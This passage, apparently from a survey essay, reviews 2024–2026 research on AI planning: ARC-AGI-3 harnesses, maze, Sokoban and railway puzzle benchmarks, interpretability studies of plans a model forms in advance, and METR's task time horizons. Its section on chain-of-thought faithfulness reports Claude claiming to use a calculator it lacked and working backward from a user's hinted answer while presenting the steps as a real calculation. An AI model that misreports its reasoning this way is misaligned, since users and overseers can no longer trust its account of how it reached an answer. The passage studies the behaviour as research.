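The foundation mainly worries that a harness contains its designers' understanding of the games. Early on, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) presents such a harness and acknowledges that only testing on the private games can show whether its tools are general.

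The offline contest has since provided such a test. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56% on the fully private games. According to ARC Prize, its leading entry in June used a small open model that played by writing and running Python. In Frieder's system, agents try a few actions at a time and save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files, which they can consult after the model's context fills up. So a harness for these games can work on games its designers have never seen. These results don't address the foundation's other objection, that such a harness may not help with anything other than ARC-AGI-3.

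### Which score measures the model

The case for the Standard harness is that every company's model gets the same interface, so differences in scores can't come from the software around it. ARC Prize also thinks a generally intelligent system should manage under these conditions, since the model sees everything it needs and can write down whatever it likes, and deciding what to write down is part of the skill. Outsiders can also read the notes, but they can't inspect the reasoning state that the adapter preserves.

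One argument for the adapter is that human testers had no notepad but could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who forgot everything after each move except a short note would probably play badly, and few people would treat the result as a measure of intelligence. Another argument is that companies train and sell models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so discarding it tests a model in a condition it wasn't trained for.

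The adapter score seems the better measure of whether a model can learn a new game and plan in it, because the humans in the baseline also have memory between moves. The adapter's settings are general, with nothing specific to grids or games, unlike a harness with instructions to build a simulator. The Standard score remains useful for comparing companies and tracking progress, as long as both results come from the Standard harness. OpenAI's models went from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months under that harness. Comparing the 7.8% with the 99.9% that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises would credit the new model with an improvement that came partly from the software.

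### Notes that work like a rule book

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, which blind trial and error can't do. ARC Prize reviewed the replays and found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of symbols.

In one game, the player changes the length and angle of coloured mechanisms by clicking on controls. Astra's notes listed the length of each mechanism and the coordinates of the control that changes it. They also contained the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is an ordered plan for the mechanisms with colours 8 and 10. In another game, the notes listed the player's position, which way it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. Astra had to discover the starting facts and the effects of each action by playing, whereas a PDDL file would have supplied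 them.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it run code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting where patrols would move. Another program compared the predictions with what happened.

A chain of thought doesn't always show how a model reached its answer. Notes in the Standard harness are better evidence because the harness discards the reasoning behind them, leaving the model little besides the notes and the record of play to use on its next move. But ARC Prize chose these examples from many replays, and doesn't report how often a written plan came before a successful level or what happens if someone alters the notes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, welcomed the finding. However, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026)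 calls the robustness of this ability the key question and expects trouble on open-ended tasks.

Familiarity with the format could also explain part of the score. Training on many generated games in the same format would probably help with the private ones, much as the foundation suspects happened with the grid puzzles. But such training couldn't teach Astra the rules of a new game, and it still had to find those in fewer moves than most people need.

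The games are also easier to plan in than most real settings. They are deterministic, so an action that worked once will work again in the same state, and every level has a definite way to win. Once Astra has worked out the rules correctly, it can plan many moves ahead without anything changing in the meantime.

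## Mazes and railway puzzles shown as images

Models usually receive ARC-AGI grids as text, and image-based exams such as MMMU hardly test planning. When a maze or railway puzzle is shown as an image, a model has to read the scene and then plan actions that work in it. In 2026, several research groups used such puzzles to study where models' plans fail.

Planning from a picture can involve four separate jobs:

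- Reading: working out where the walls, the player and the goal are.
- Predicting: working out how each action changes the scene.
- Choosing: finding a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
- Repairing: using what went wrong in a failed plan to make a better one.

Unlike a PDDL task, a puzzle shown as an image requires the model to read the scene before it can plan. A model that misplaces one wall of a maze can score zero, as can one that reads the maze perfectly but plans a route into a dead end. Researchers can distinguish these errors by giving the model the same puzzle as an image and as text, then using the difference in score to measure how much reading the image hurts performance. They can also give the model a finished plan and ask what will happen, which tests only prediction.

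### MazeBench

*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) introduced MazeBench, a set of 110 computer-generated mazes drawn like an old video game. The player has to cross a square grid to a treasure on the opposite side, avoiding walls and traps. The 100 core mazes have up to 13 × 13 cells, and 28 of them have no path to the treasure. The other ten mazes have 20 × 20 cells. The model must say whether the treasure can be reached, give the length of the shortest path, and list the moves. It gets credit only if everything is right, and the path has to match one on a stored list of shortest paths.

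The first tests ran in March 2026, and Rodríguez Salgado added GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in April. These are the numbers of core mazes solved from the image at each level of reasoning effort:

| Model | None | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 | not tested |

Eight of GPT-5.5's 15 successes without reasoning were on a group of nearly empty mazes, where the path is a straight line. It solved two of 15 mazes with walls in a quarter of the cells. Rodríguez Salgado concludes that the model reads the images well enough but fails at planning. That is probably right, but a nearly empty maze has few walls to misread, so success there shows only that the model can find the player, the treasure and the size of the grid.

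Claude mainly struggled to read the images. When Opus 4.7 received the correct grid as text, with one symbol per cell, its score rose from 31% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 2% to 80% at the same effort. In one case, Opus 4.6 mistook an 8 × 8 maze for a 10 × 10 one and then carefully searched the wrong grid.

### Copying the grid and searching it in words

In their visible working, the Claude models typically write out the maze row by row, noting which cells are walls. They then follow a path through their own copy until they meet a wall, go back, try another, and compare the lengths. Rodríguez Salgado also tried a prompt that forbade text grids and step-by-step search and told the model to trace the path by eye. Sonnet 4.6 still wrote out the rows. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this prompt and 19 with the usual one.

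Rodríguez Salgado infers from this that even the best models solve mazes by brute force and that their high scores are not evidence of visual planning. The evidence for the copying is good for Claude. It is indirect for GPT-5.5, whose reasoning is hidden, and is mainly that the model solves more mazes when it writes more tokens.

The term "brute force" is too strong. The BFS in the paper's title stands for breadth-first search, a standard method that visits cells in order of their distance from the start and never needs to visit one twice. The quoted Claude traces look more like trial and error along one path at a time. At low effort, GPT-5.5 wrote about 1,000 tokens per maze, including the answer. That is enough to mention each of the 81 cells in a 9 × 9 maze about twelve times, but far too few to list every route through a fairly open maze.

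The results on the ten very large mazes are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-5.5 solved four, and Rodríguez Salgado interprets this as the point where the search no longer fits in the available tokens. Three of those four had no path, so the model gave an accepted path for only one of the seven mazes that had one. In two of its six failures, it reached an output limit of 8,192 tokens, one eighth of the limit that Gemini sometimes reached on renamed planning tasks. In another, it wrongly claimed that no path existed.

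In the remaining three failures, GPT-5.5 gave the right length but a path that wasn't on the list. The scoring may have rejected valid answers, because the list stopped at 50 paths per maze and a route that can pass each of six obstacles on either side has 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 equally short versions. One of these paths was 42 steps long. Without detours, no two cells in a 20 × 20 grid are more than 38 steps apart, so the model is unlikely to have got 42 by guessing.

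Rodríguez Salgado also contrasts the models with people, saying that people trace such a maze in seconds. The study didn't time any people, though, and many people solve a hard printed maze by following corridors to dead ends and backtracking.

### Does search count as planning?

The disagreement is partly about the word "genuine". Rodríguez Salgado asks whether models solve mazes by "genuine planning" or by search. "Genuine" here means planning as people supposedly do, by taking in the layout and seeing the route without listing steps. Claude clearly doesn't do that in its written traces.

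In automated planning, however, search is the normal way to plan, and the definition used since the first section does not require a particular method. Fast Downward also searches through symbols, and nobody denies that it plans. Even LeCun counted searching over possible answers as part of reasoning. In these traces, Claude goes back and tries something else, which Newport had said language models could never do.

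This view contrasts genuine planning with pattern matching, and the MazeBench results are fairly good evidence of planning in this sense. The models are unlikely to have memorised the mazes, because a program generated them, and GPT-5.5's score falls from 96 to 15 when it can't work through the steps.

Only this second sense matters to someone who just wants a correct route. The human-like sense matters more when time is short, or when a scene doesn't divide neatly into cells that a model can write down.

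A model might also plan in pictures instead of words. In *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) used mazes, Sokoban and four other puzzles to test models that can draw images as well as read them. The models' own drawings helped on some easy puzzles and became unreliable on harder ones.

The researchers also supplied correct pictures, to see whether bad drawing was the problem. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that reads images but doesn't draw, solved 25% of the easy mazes with written reasoning alone. It still solved 25% when it received a correct new picture after every move, although one illegal move ended the attempt in that version. It solved 90% when it received the original picture with grid lines and coordinates added, which made the maze easier to turn into a grid of symbols.

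### Mazes and Sokoban by November 2026

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, tested newer models on mazes and Sokoban, with every board given both as an image and as text. The models had to write a full plan in one reply:

| Model | Mazes, image | Mazes, text | Sokoban, image | Sokoban, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 89.3% | 82.2% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.8% | 98.7% | 82.2% | 80.0% |
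| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 13.8% | 48.9% | 1.3% | 8.9% |

Reading the puzzle from an image barely hurts the two commercial models' performance, so the large gap that MazeBench found for Claude is not a general limit of multimodal models. Their remaining failures are in planning. In another version of Sokoban, the models made up to three moves at a time and then saw the new board, so they had little to keep track of. They still failed 13–19% of the levels, and 131 of their 140 failures ended with a push that made the level unsolvable. In a maze, by contrast, a player who takes a wrong step can walk back and loses only time.

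The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking has trouble counting rows and columns. It correctly located a marked cell 83.3% of the time when the grid was shown as text and 23.3% when it was shown as an image. Adding row and column labels to the image raised its accuracy on images to 75.4%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained only the part of the model that handles images, using questions about what was where on a board. The model's success rate on mazes rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, although the training included no mazes. The model could already plan these routes but had been misreading the boards. A related model, which couldn't apply the rules of Sokoban even when the board was given as text, learned to locate cells perfectly but still solved almost no Sokoban levels.

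Poor planning can also hide how badly a model reads images. The small model lost only 7.6 points when Sokoban was shown as an image instead of text, because it failed nearly every level even with text. On mazes, where it moved a few steps at a time and planning was easier, it lost 37.7 points. A small difference between image and text scores is therefore evidence of good vision only if both scores are high.

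### Railway puzzles

*Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, Railbound-Bench, based on the rules of a puzzle game. The picture shows a board with some rails, several numbered cars and an engine. The model adds pieces of track to empty cells and submits the whole layout at once. A simulator then moves all the cars together, one cell per step. The cars must reach the engine in numerical order without derailing or colliding. Some boards also have tunnels, stations where a car must stop, and gates that open when a car crosses a button.

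The main set has 200 hard puzzles. The model has no tools and may use only as many new pieces of track as the shortest solution the researchers found. After a failure, it sees pictures of what went wrong and may submit another layout, up to five in total.

| Model | First attempt | Within five | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.5% | 59.5% | 16.1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.5% | 39.5% | 5.4 million |
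| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 2.5% | 10.0% | 97.4 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1.5 million |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 48.9 million |

The other four models scored 4% or less. The nine models tested included no Gemini model, no Claude model above Haiku 5.5 and no GPT-6.2 model, so the best system available in November 2026 may well have scored higher than 59.5%. The researchers didn't test people. On an easier set of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 66.8% on the first attempt and 90.9% within five attempts.

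GPT-6 Astra's result is surprising given its near-perfect scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. A player in those games sees the effect of each move before choosing the next, while the railway puzzles require a complete plan before anything moves. Astra also wrote a third as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol, so it may have done less reasoning.

### Reading and predicting without planning

Li and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Terra several tasks on the same 180 puzzles from the easier set to find where it failed. Terra copied 97.2% of the boards without error. It correctly described the state of the board after all four step counts tested (1, 3, 5 and 10) in 91.3% of cases when given a working layout as text, and in 70.2% when given an image of the layout. But only 22.8% of its own first layouts worked. Giving it the exact board as text raised this to just 24.3%, so reading the board was not the main obstacle.

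Some gap between predicting and planning is expected, since checking a plan is usually easier than finding one. Terra had to follow one layout for ten steps to make a prediction, but had to choose among a huge number of layouts to make a plan.

Puzzles were harder for both models when the cars' routes shared more track. Among puzzles that took the researchers' search program a similar, medium amount of work, Terra solved 76% within five attempts when the routes shared at most two cells, but only 4% when they shared more than twelve. GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 100% to 80%. This is the difficulty of the Sussman anomaly on a larger scale, because each car's route is a separate part of the goal, and a piece of track that is right for one car can send another the wrong way.

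These detailed tests used only Terra, which doesn't represent the strongest models well. Most of its failed first layouts on the easier set derailed a car, while almost half of GPT-6.1 Sol's failed because cars interfered with each other. Terra also reasoned very little, averaging about 1,600 recorded tokens per answer on that set, compared with about 8,500 for Sol. Li and colleagues ran each model at one effort setting, so nobody knows how far Terra's 22.8% would rise with more thinking. On MazeBench, reasoning accounted for most of the difference between failure and success. But more tokens alone are not enough, since DeepSeek's model wrote six times as many as Sol on the hard set and solved far fewer puzzles.

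### Fixing one fault and causing another

Terra's first layouts failed 417 times over three runs. Given pictures of each failure, Terra fixed the reported fault in its next layout 175 times, but only 43 of those layouts solved the puzzle. The other 132 failed somewhere else. Typically, the model changes one piece of track, which fixes the fault for the first car but derails the second.

The researchers also had Terra start again without seeing its failed layout. The new layout avoided the old fault in only 70 cases, and 18 of these solved the puzzle. So the pictures helped Terra remove the fault it was shown, but once that fault was gone, everything else worked about one time in four, with or without the pictures. When both methods were given 40,000 tokens per puzzle, fresh attempts solved 40.6% and attempts with pictures solved 39.1%, a difference easily explained by chance.

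GPT-6.1 Sol appears to be better at repair. On the hard set, it later solved 58 of the 139 puzzles it had failed at first, raising its score from 30.5% to 59.5%. But no comparison was run with fresh attempts, so some of that gain may come from having more tries.

### Rooms and robots

A model can turn a picture of a grid into text cell by cell, but a real room is much harder to write down this way. In May 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues tested 13 models on 3D scans of indoor scenes in *Planning with the Views*. Two of the tasks only required the model to follow a camera. From four options, it picked either the view that a series of camera moves would produce or the moves that connect two views. In the planning task, the model saw a starting view, a target view and a map from above. It then moved the camera for up to ten turns and had to say where the target view was taken from, to within half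 a metre and 30 degrees.

GPT-5.4 Pro scored 53.2% and 50.6% on the camera-following tasks and 19.9% on planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best planning score, 21.3%. Part of the gap between the two kinds of task comes from guessing, which scores about 25% on the multiple-choice camera-following tasks and almost nothing on planning. The correction for guessing used earlier for MMMU lowers GPT-5.4 Pro's camera-following scores to about 38% and 34%, still above its planning score. Allowing Gemini thirty turns raised its planning score only to 23.2%.

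In 112 of Gemini's 113 successes, the camera had already been close enough to the target position to count as correct before the model answered. Wang and colleagues conclude that models find the target by moving until they see it, and cannot work out its position in advance. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because the model sees its own position after each move. Walking up to the target is therefore a sensible strategy even for a model that could have worked out the answer.

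Training also reduces the weakness. The researchers let Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, explore the scenes, then trained it on its own attempts. Even a failed attempt shows how to get from its first view to its last, so it becomes a correct example if the last view is treated as the target. Repeated rounds of exploration and training raised the model's planning score from 2.5% to 47.8%, more than twice that of the best commercial model tested, though the trained model, too, mostly approached the target before answering.

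In October, *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite gap. It tested 28 models on 699 questions about photographs and simulated scenes, including questions on understanding space, following events over time, and planning several steps.

| Model | Understanding space | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 66.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5% | 63.5% |
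| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.5% | 63.5% |

Qwen3.8-Max had the best overall score, 75.0%. Four of these five commercial models did better at planning than at understanding space. However, the two kinds of question use different scenes, and the spatial ones include deliberate traps such as mirrors, so the scores don't show that planning is easier in general. The plans are also short, with none needing more than ten steps and 87% needing six or fewer. Even so, scores varied widely between kinds of plan. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved only 10% of the tasks that involve rearranging objects, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 62%. In ten models that can run with or without extended thinking, turning it on raised planning scores by an average of 31.1 points and spatial scores by 15.2, in line with the large effect of reasoning on MazeBench.

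Longer plans are also harder for models working from photographs of real scenes. *Spatially Grounded Long-Horizon Task Planning in the Wild* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models on planning a robot's actions from one photograph and marking where each action should happen. With detailed instructions, Gemini 3 Flash got 67.2% of plans with one to four actions completely right, but only 42.7% of those with nine or more. The share of individual steps it got right stayed at about 75%. If its mistakes were independent, it would get every step of a five-step plan right only 24% of the time, so the mistakes must have clustered in certain scenes. Vague instructions such as "tidy up the table" hurt long plans most, reducing the share it got right to 17.9%.

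## Looking inside models for plans made in advance

A correct answer doesn't show how a model produced it. Suppose a model writes a second line that rhymes with the first. It may have chosen the rhyming word first and written the line to lead up to it, or it may have chosen the word only when it reached the end of the line. The poem could be identical either way, so to tell which happened, researchers have to look at the model's internal computations, and preferably change them.

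### What would count as a plan

At every token, each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Anyone with access to the model can read and edit these numbers while it runs. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call something in the activations a plan only if it meets two conditions. It must represent a later word and cause the model to write that word, and it must shape the words in between so that they lead up to the later word.

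Reading a future word from the activations is not enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a simple program could probably predict its next several numbers from its activations, but counting in twos takes no planning. The second condition also matters, because a model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

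This planning is less demanding than planning in Blocks World. The later word is the goal and a sequence of steps leads to it, but no step has strict preconditions and many different sequences would work.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025), Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Asked to complete a rhyming couplet that opened with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

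Neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a second network to imitate much of Claude's internal processing with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, then traced which features contributed to a given word. Because the tracing describes the second network, they checked their conclusions by changing the same features in Claude itself.

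Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyme, which had activated the two candidate words.

The team then changed these features:

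- With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit".
- With "green" added and both rhyming words suppressed, it could end the line in "green", which doesn't rhyme.
- The same edit at any other token had no effect on the last word, so the choice depended on the line break.

The planned word also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the team suppressed these features, Claude dropped the comparison and built the line differently. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

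In a random sample of 25 other poems, the team added either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. This result is better evidence of control over the last word than of planning the whole line. Three of the four "green" lines that Lindsey and colleagues print end in "and green", as in "helpful and green", and adding an adjective after "and" takes little planning. Some of the "rabbit" lines are stronger evidence of planning. For example, after a first line about moonlight, Claude wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit".

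The team acknowledges most of the study's considerable limits. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the imitation network lacked the right features or because Claude doesn't always plan. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and a person needs hours to interpret the results. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because they don't have access to Claude's internals.

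Still, a few good cases are enough to refute a universal claim. LeCun said in 2024 that language models produce one word after another without planning. Claude did write the carrot poem one word at a time, but it chose the last word of the second line before starting that line.

### Plans in chess and Sokoban networks

Researchers had found stronger evidence of planning in networks that play games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program, as AlphaGo did. They removed the search program, so any looking ahead had to happen inside the network.

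"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In each, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The network only has to output the first move, but if it looks ahead, it should also represent the third.

To test this, the team replaced the activations for one square of the board with activations from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the third move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the square where the two positions differed, no other square had as much as a third of this effect on the logarithm of the odds. A simple program could also identify the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared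 with 15% for a network with random parameters.

Jenner and colleagues chose positions where looking ahead was likely to matter, and tested only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though this behavior varies greatly with the position.

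A network may not follow a plan it has found, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that it failed to find the right one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of chess puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favour the winning move but its final output is a different move. Many of the winning moves sacrifice a piece, and the later layers favour safer play. When the researchers steered the network away from safer play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

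In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for whole plans in a small network trained to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. For each square of the board, they tried to predict from the network's activations whether it would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes from both ends and abandon ones that turned out to be blocked. Its routes improved when the researchers gave it more time to compute by making it stand still for five steps before its first move.

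The team then built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They edited its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the start of the long one:

| Route changed | Took the long route after the edit | After a random edit of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

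These figures are for the last of the network's three layers. The result is strong evidence that the arrows guide the network's behaviour. It is slightly weaker than it looks because the team repeated part of the edit at every step, which kept pushing the network away from the short route, instead of changing the plan once and letting the network carry it out.

Games make it easier to look for plans inside a model. A chess puzzle has one best continuation, so researchers know which future move to look for. Leela and the Sokoban network both keep information about a square at a matching place in their activations, so researchers also know where to look. And people have written chess and Sokoban programs for decades, so researchers know what a search might look like. A sentence, by contrast, can continue in thousands of acceptable ways, and researchers don't know in advance which later word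 a model might be planning or where it would store it. Rhyme is an exception, because researchers know roughly which word to look for and where in the text it will appear.

### Models that improvise

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The rhyme is as good as Claude's, but Gemma improvised it, since the features for "habit" did not affect the output until just before the model wrote the word.

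The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which takes an extra instruction containing the number 1. Features for that "1" were already active when the model wrote the comma before the instruction. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed. They classified 13 of the 60 programming tasks the model could solve as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the rest. They found no rule for which tasks it planned.

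Hanna and Ameisen tested how planning changes with model size, using the Qwen-3 family of open models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". In tests of this kind, models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", the more common word. The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right, partly because of features for the coming noun, and suppressing those features made it less accurate. In the middle-sized models that often failed, strengthening these features greatly improved performance, so these models already had part of the mechanism.

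Planning a single word ahead is much easier than planning a line. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had, so the models planned the rhyme but not the words before it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *What's the Plan?*, they report implicit planning in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They too could change the rhyme by editing activations at the end of the first line. They also gave the model the second line alone, with its last word removed, and asked it to fill in the word. Even without the first line, the model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words in the second line must have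 made that rhyme more likely.

The first of these results is weak evidence of planning, because the last word of the first line determines the rhyme. Changing "fright" to "fear" in the model's activations will change the rhyme even if the model only looks back at that word when it produces the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) separated the two possibilities by editing the last word and the line break independently. In the largest model of each of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But only Gemma-3-27B used this information. Replacing its activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 63% of attempts. The effect was close to zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which looked back to the rhyming word throughout. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, so it is imprecise, but the difference from the other models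 is very large.

| Study | Models | Where changing the rhyme worked | Did earlier words lead up to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes, in selected poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Just before the rhyme | No, in one couplet |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | End of first line, in larger models | Little sign of it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, up to 32B | Last word of first line; also line break in two models | Yes, more than chance |
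| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70B | Last word of first line; also line break in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |

The remaining disagreement, about whether earlier words lead up to the rhyme, may be mostly about how far before the rhyme this starts. Hanna and Ameisen found some features that prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", a few words before it ends. Maar and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-9B the rhyme usually influences the choice of words near the end of the line. A model that sets up its last few words would pass Maar's fill-in test even if it had not planned the line from the start.

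Size clearly helps within a family, but it isn't the whole explanation. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme at the line break in Gemma-2-9B, but Ma and Rui could not in a Llama model nearly eight times as large. Nobody has explained what makes the Gemma models different. These models are small or old by the standards of December 2026, so we can infer little from these results about how far ahead the current leading models plan internally.

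### Whether the chain of thought can be trusted

A reasoning model can write down its plan, which would make plans much easier to find if the text were a reliable record. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude's written steps with its internal features in three cases. In one, Claude needed the square root of 0.64 for a calculation. It wrote that it was working out the square root of 64, and its features showed that it was. In another, Claude was asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute unaided, and it claimed to use a calculator it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of any calculation, though their method could have missed one.

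The third case was the same cosine problem with a hint. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and reported the cosine as 0.8. The written response looks like a calculation that happens to confirm the user's answer, but Claude had worked backward from that answer. This is also planning of a sort, since Claude chose an intermediate step to reach a known goal.

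The researchers confirmed this by changing the hint. Claude's working changed to fit each new answer, whereas in the square-root problem it arrived at 8 whatever the user suggested. Changing the hint requires no access to the model's internals, so researchers can do it on any chat service. Maar and colleagues cite two such studies. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models nudged towards a wrong answer often justified it, and Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that newer reasoning models do this too.

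Explanations that a model gives afterwards are even less reliable. Claude adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and finding the last digit along another. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the textbook method of carrying the one, because it had learned to explain addition separately from learning to add.

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kambhampati's group questioned the link between steps and answers in a different way. They trained small models from scratch to solve mazes, using examples that listed the steps of a standard search before the solution. Even models trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid steps followed by a correct route. The group then trained models on steps from unrelated mazes. These models did about as well as the others, and better in some tests, so any benefit from the extra text did not come from a valid search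 of the maze in question.

Small models trained to copy a search may be a poor guide to large models trained by reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever writing habits lead to right answers. But the usual reward doesn't check the steps either, which limits this objection. The large gains from reasoning on MazeBench show that writing more helps, but not that the steps have to be true.

A better reply is that the made-up cases differ from a plan with several hundred actions. In those cases, Claude invented its working for a cosine it couldn't calculate, or adjusted its working to reach an answer it already had. Because a model has limited computation per token, it is unlikely to work out a plan of several hundred actions silently and then write an unrelated explanation. This argument rests on feasibility, so it applies less to short problems and to models that can do more computation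 without writing it out.

The presence of an idea in a chain of thought is also better evidence than its absence. Gemini almost certainly recognised Sokoban in a renamed task, because it named the puzzle, but the fact that it didn't name other puzzles is much weaker evidence that it failed to recognise them.

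## How long a task an agent can finish

The plans that researchers have found inside models cover a line of verse or a few moves of a game. Most paid work takes much longer, and nobody can list all its steps at the start. Someone repairing a program tries a fix, sees that it breaks something else, and tries a different approach. To do such work, a model has to run as an agent, which means it acts through tools such as a command line or a browser, looks at the result, and chooses the next action.

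Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, give further reasons for looking beyond exams and puzzles. Benchmark tasks are often artificial, designers often select questions that current models get wrong, and new benchmarks saturate increasingly quickly. Benchmarks also lack a common unit, so 60% on one can't be compared with 60% on another. They therefore measured every task by how long it takes a skilled person.

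### Measuring difficulty in human time

Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measure a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It doesn't measure how long the model runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

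The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. These five show the range:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
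| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster |

METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70.

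Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fitting program searches for the *h* and *β* that best match the results.

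Suppose it finds *h* = 100 minutes and *β* = 0.86. For a 20-minute task, ln 100 − ln 20 is 1.61. Multiplying by 0.86 gives 1.38, and the formula turns this into a success rate of 80%. The curve also gives these values:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 100 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 21% |

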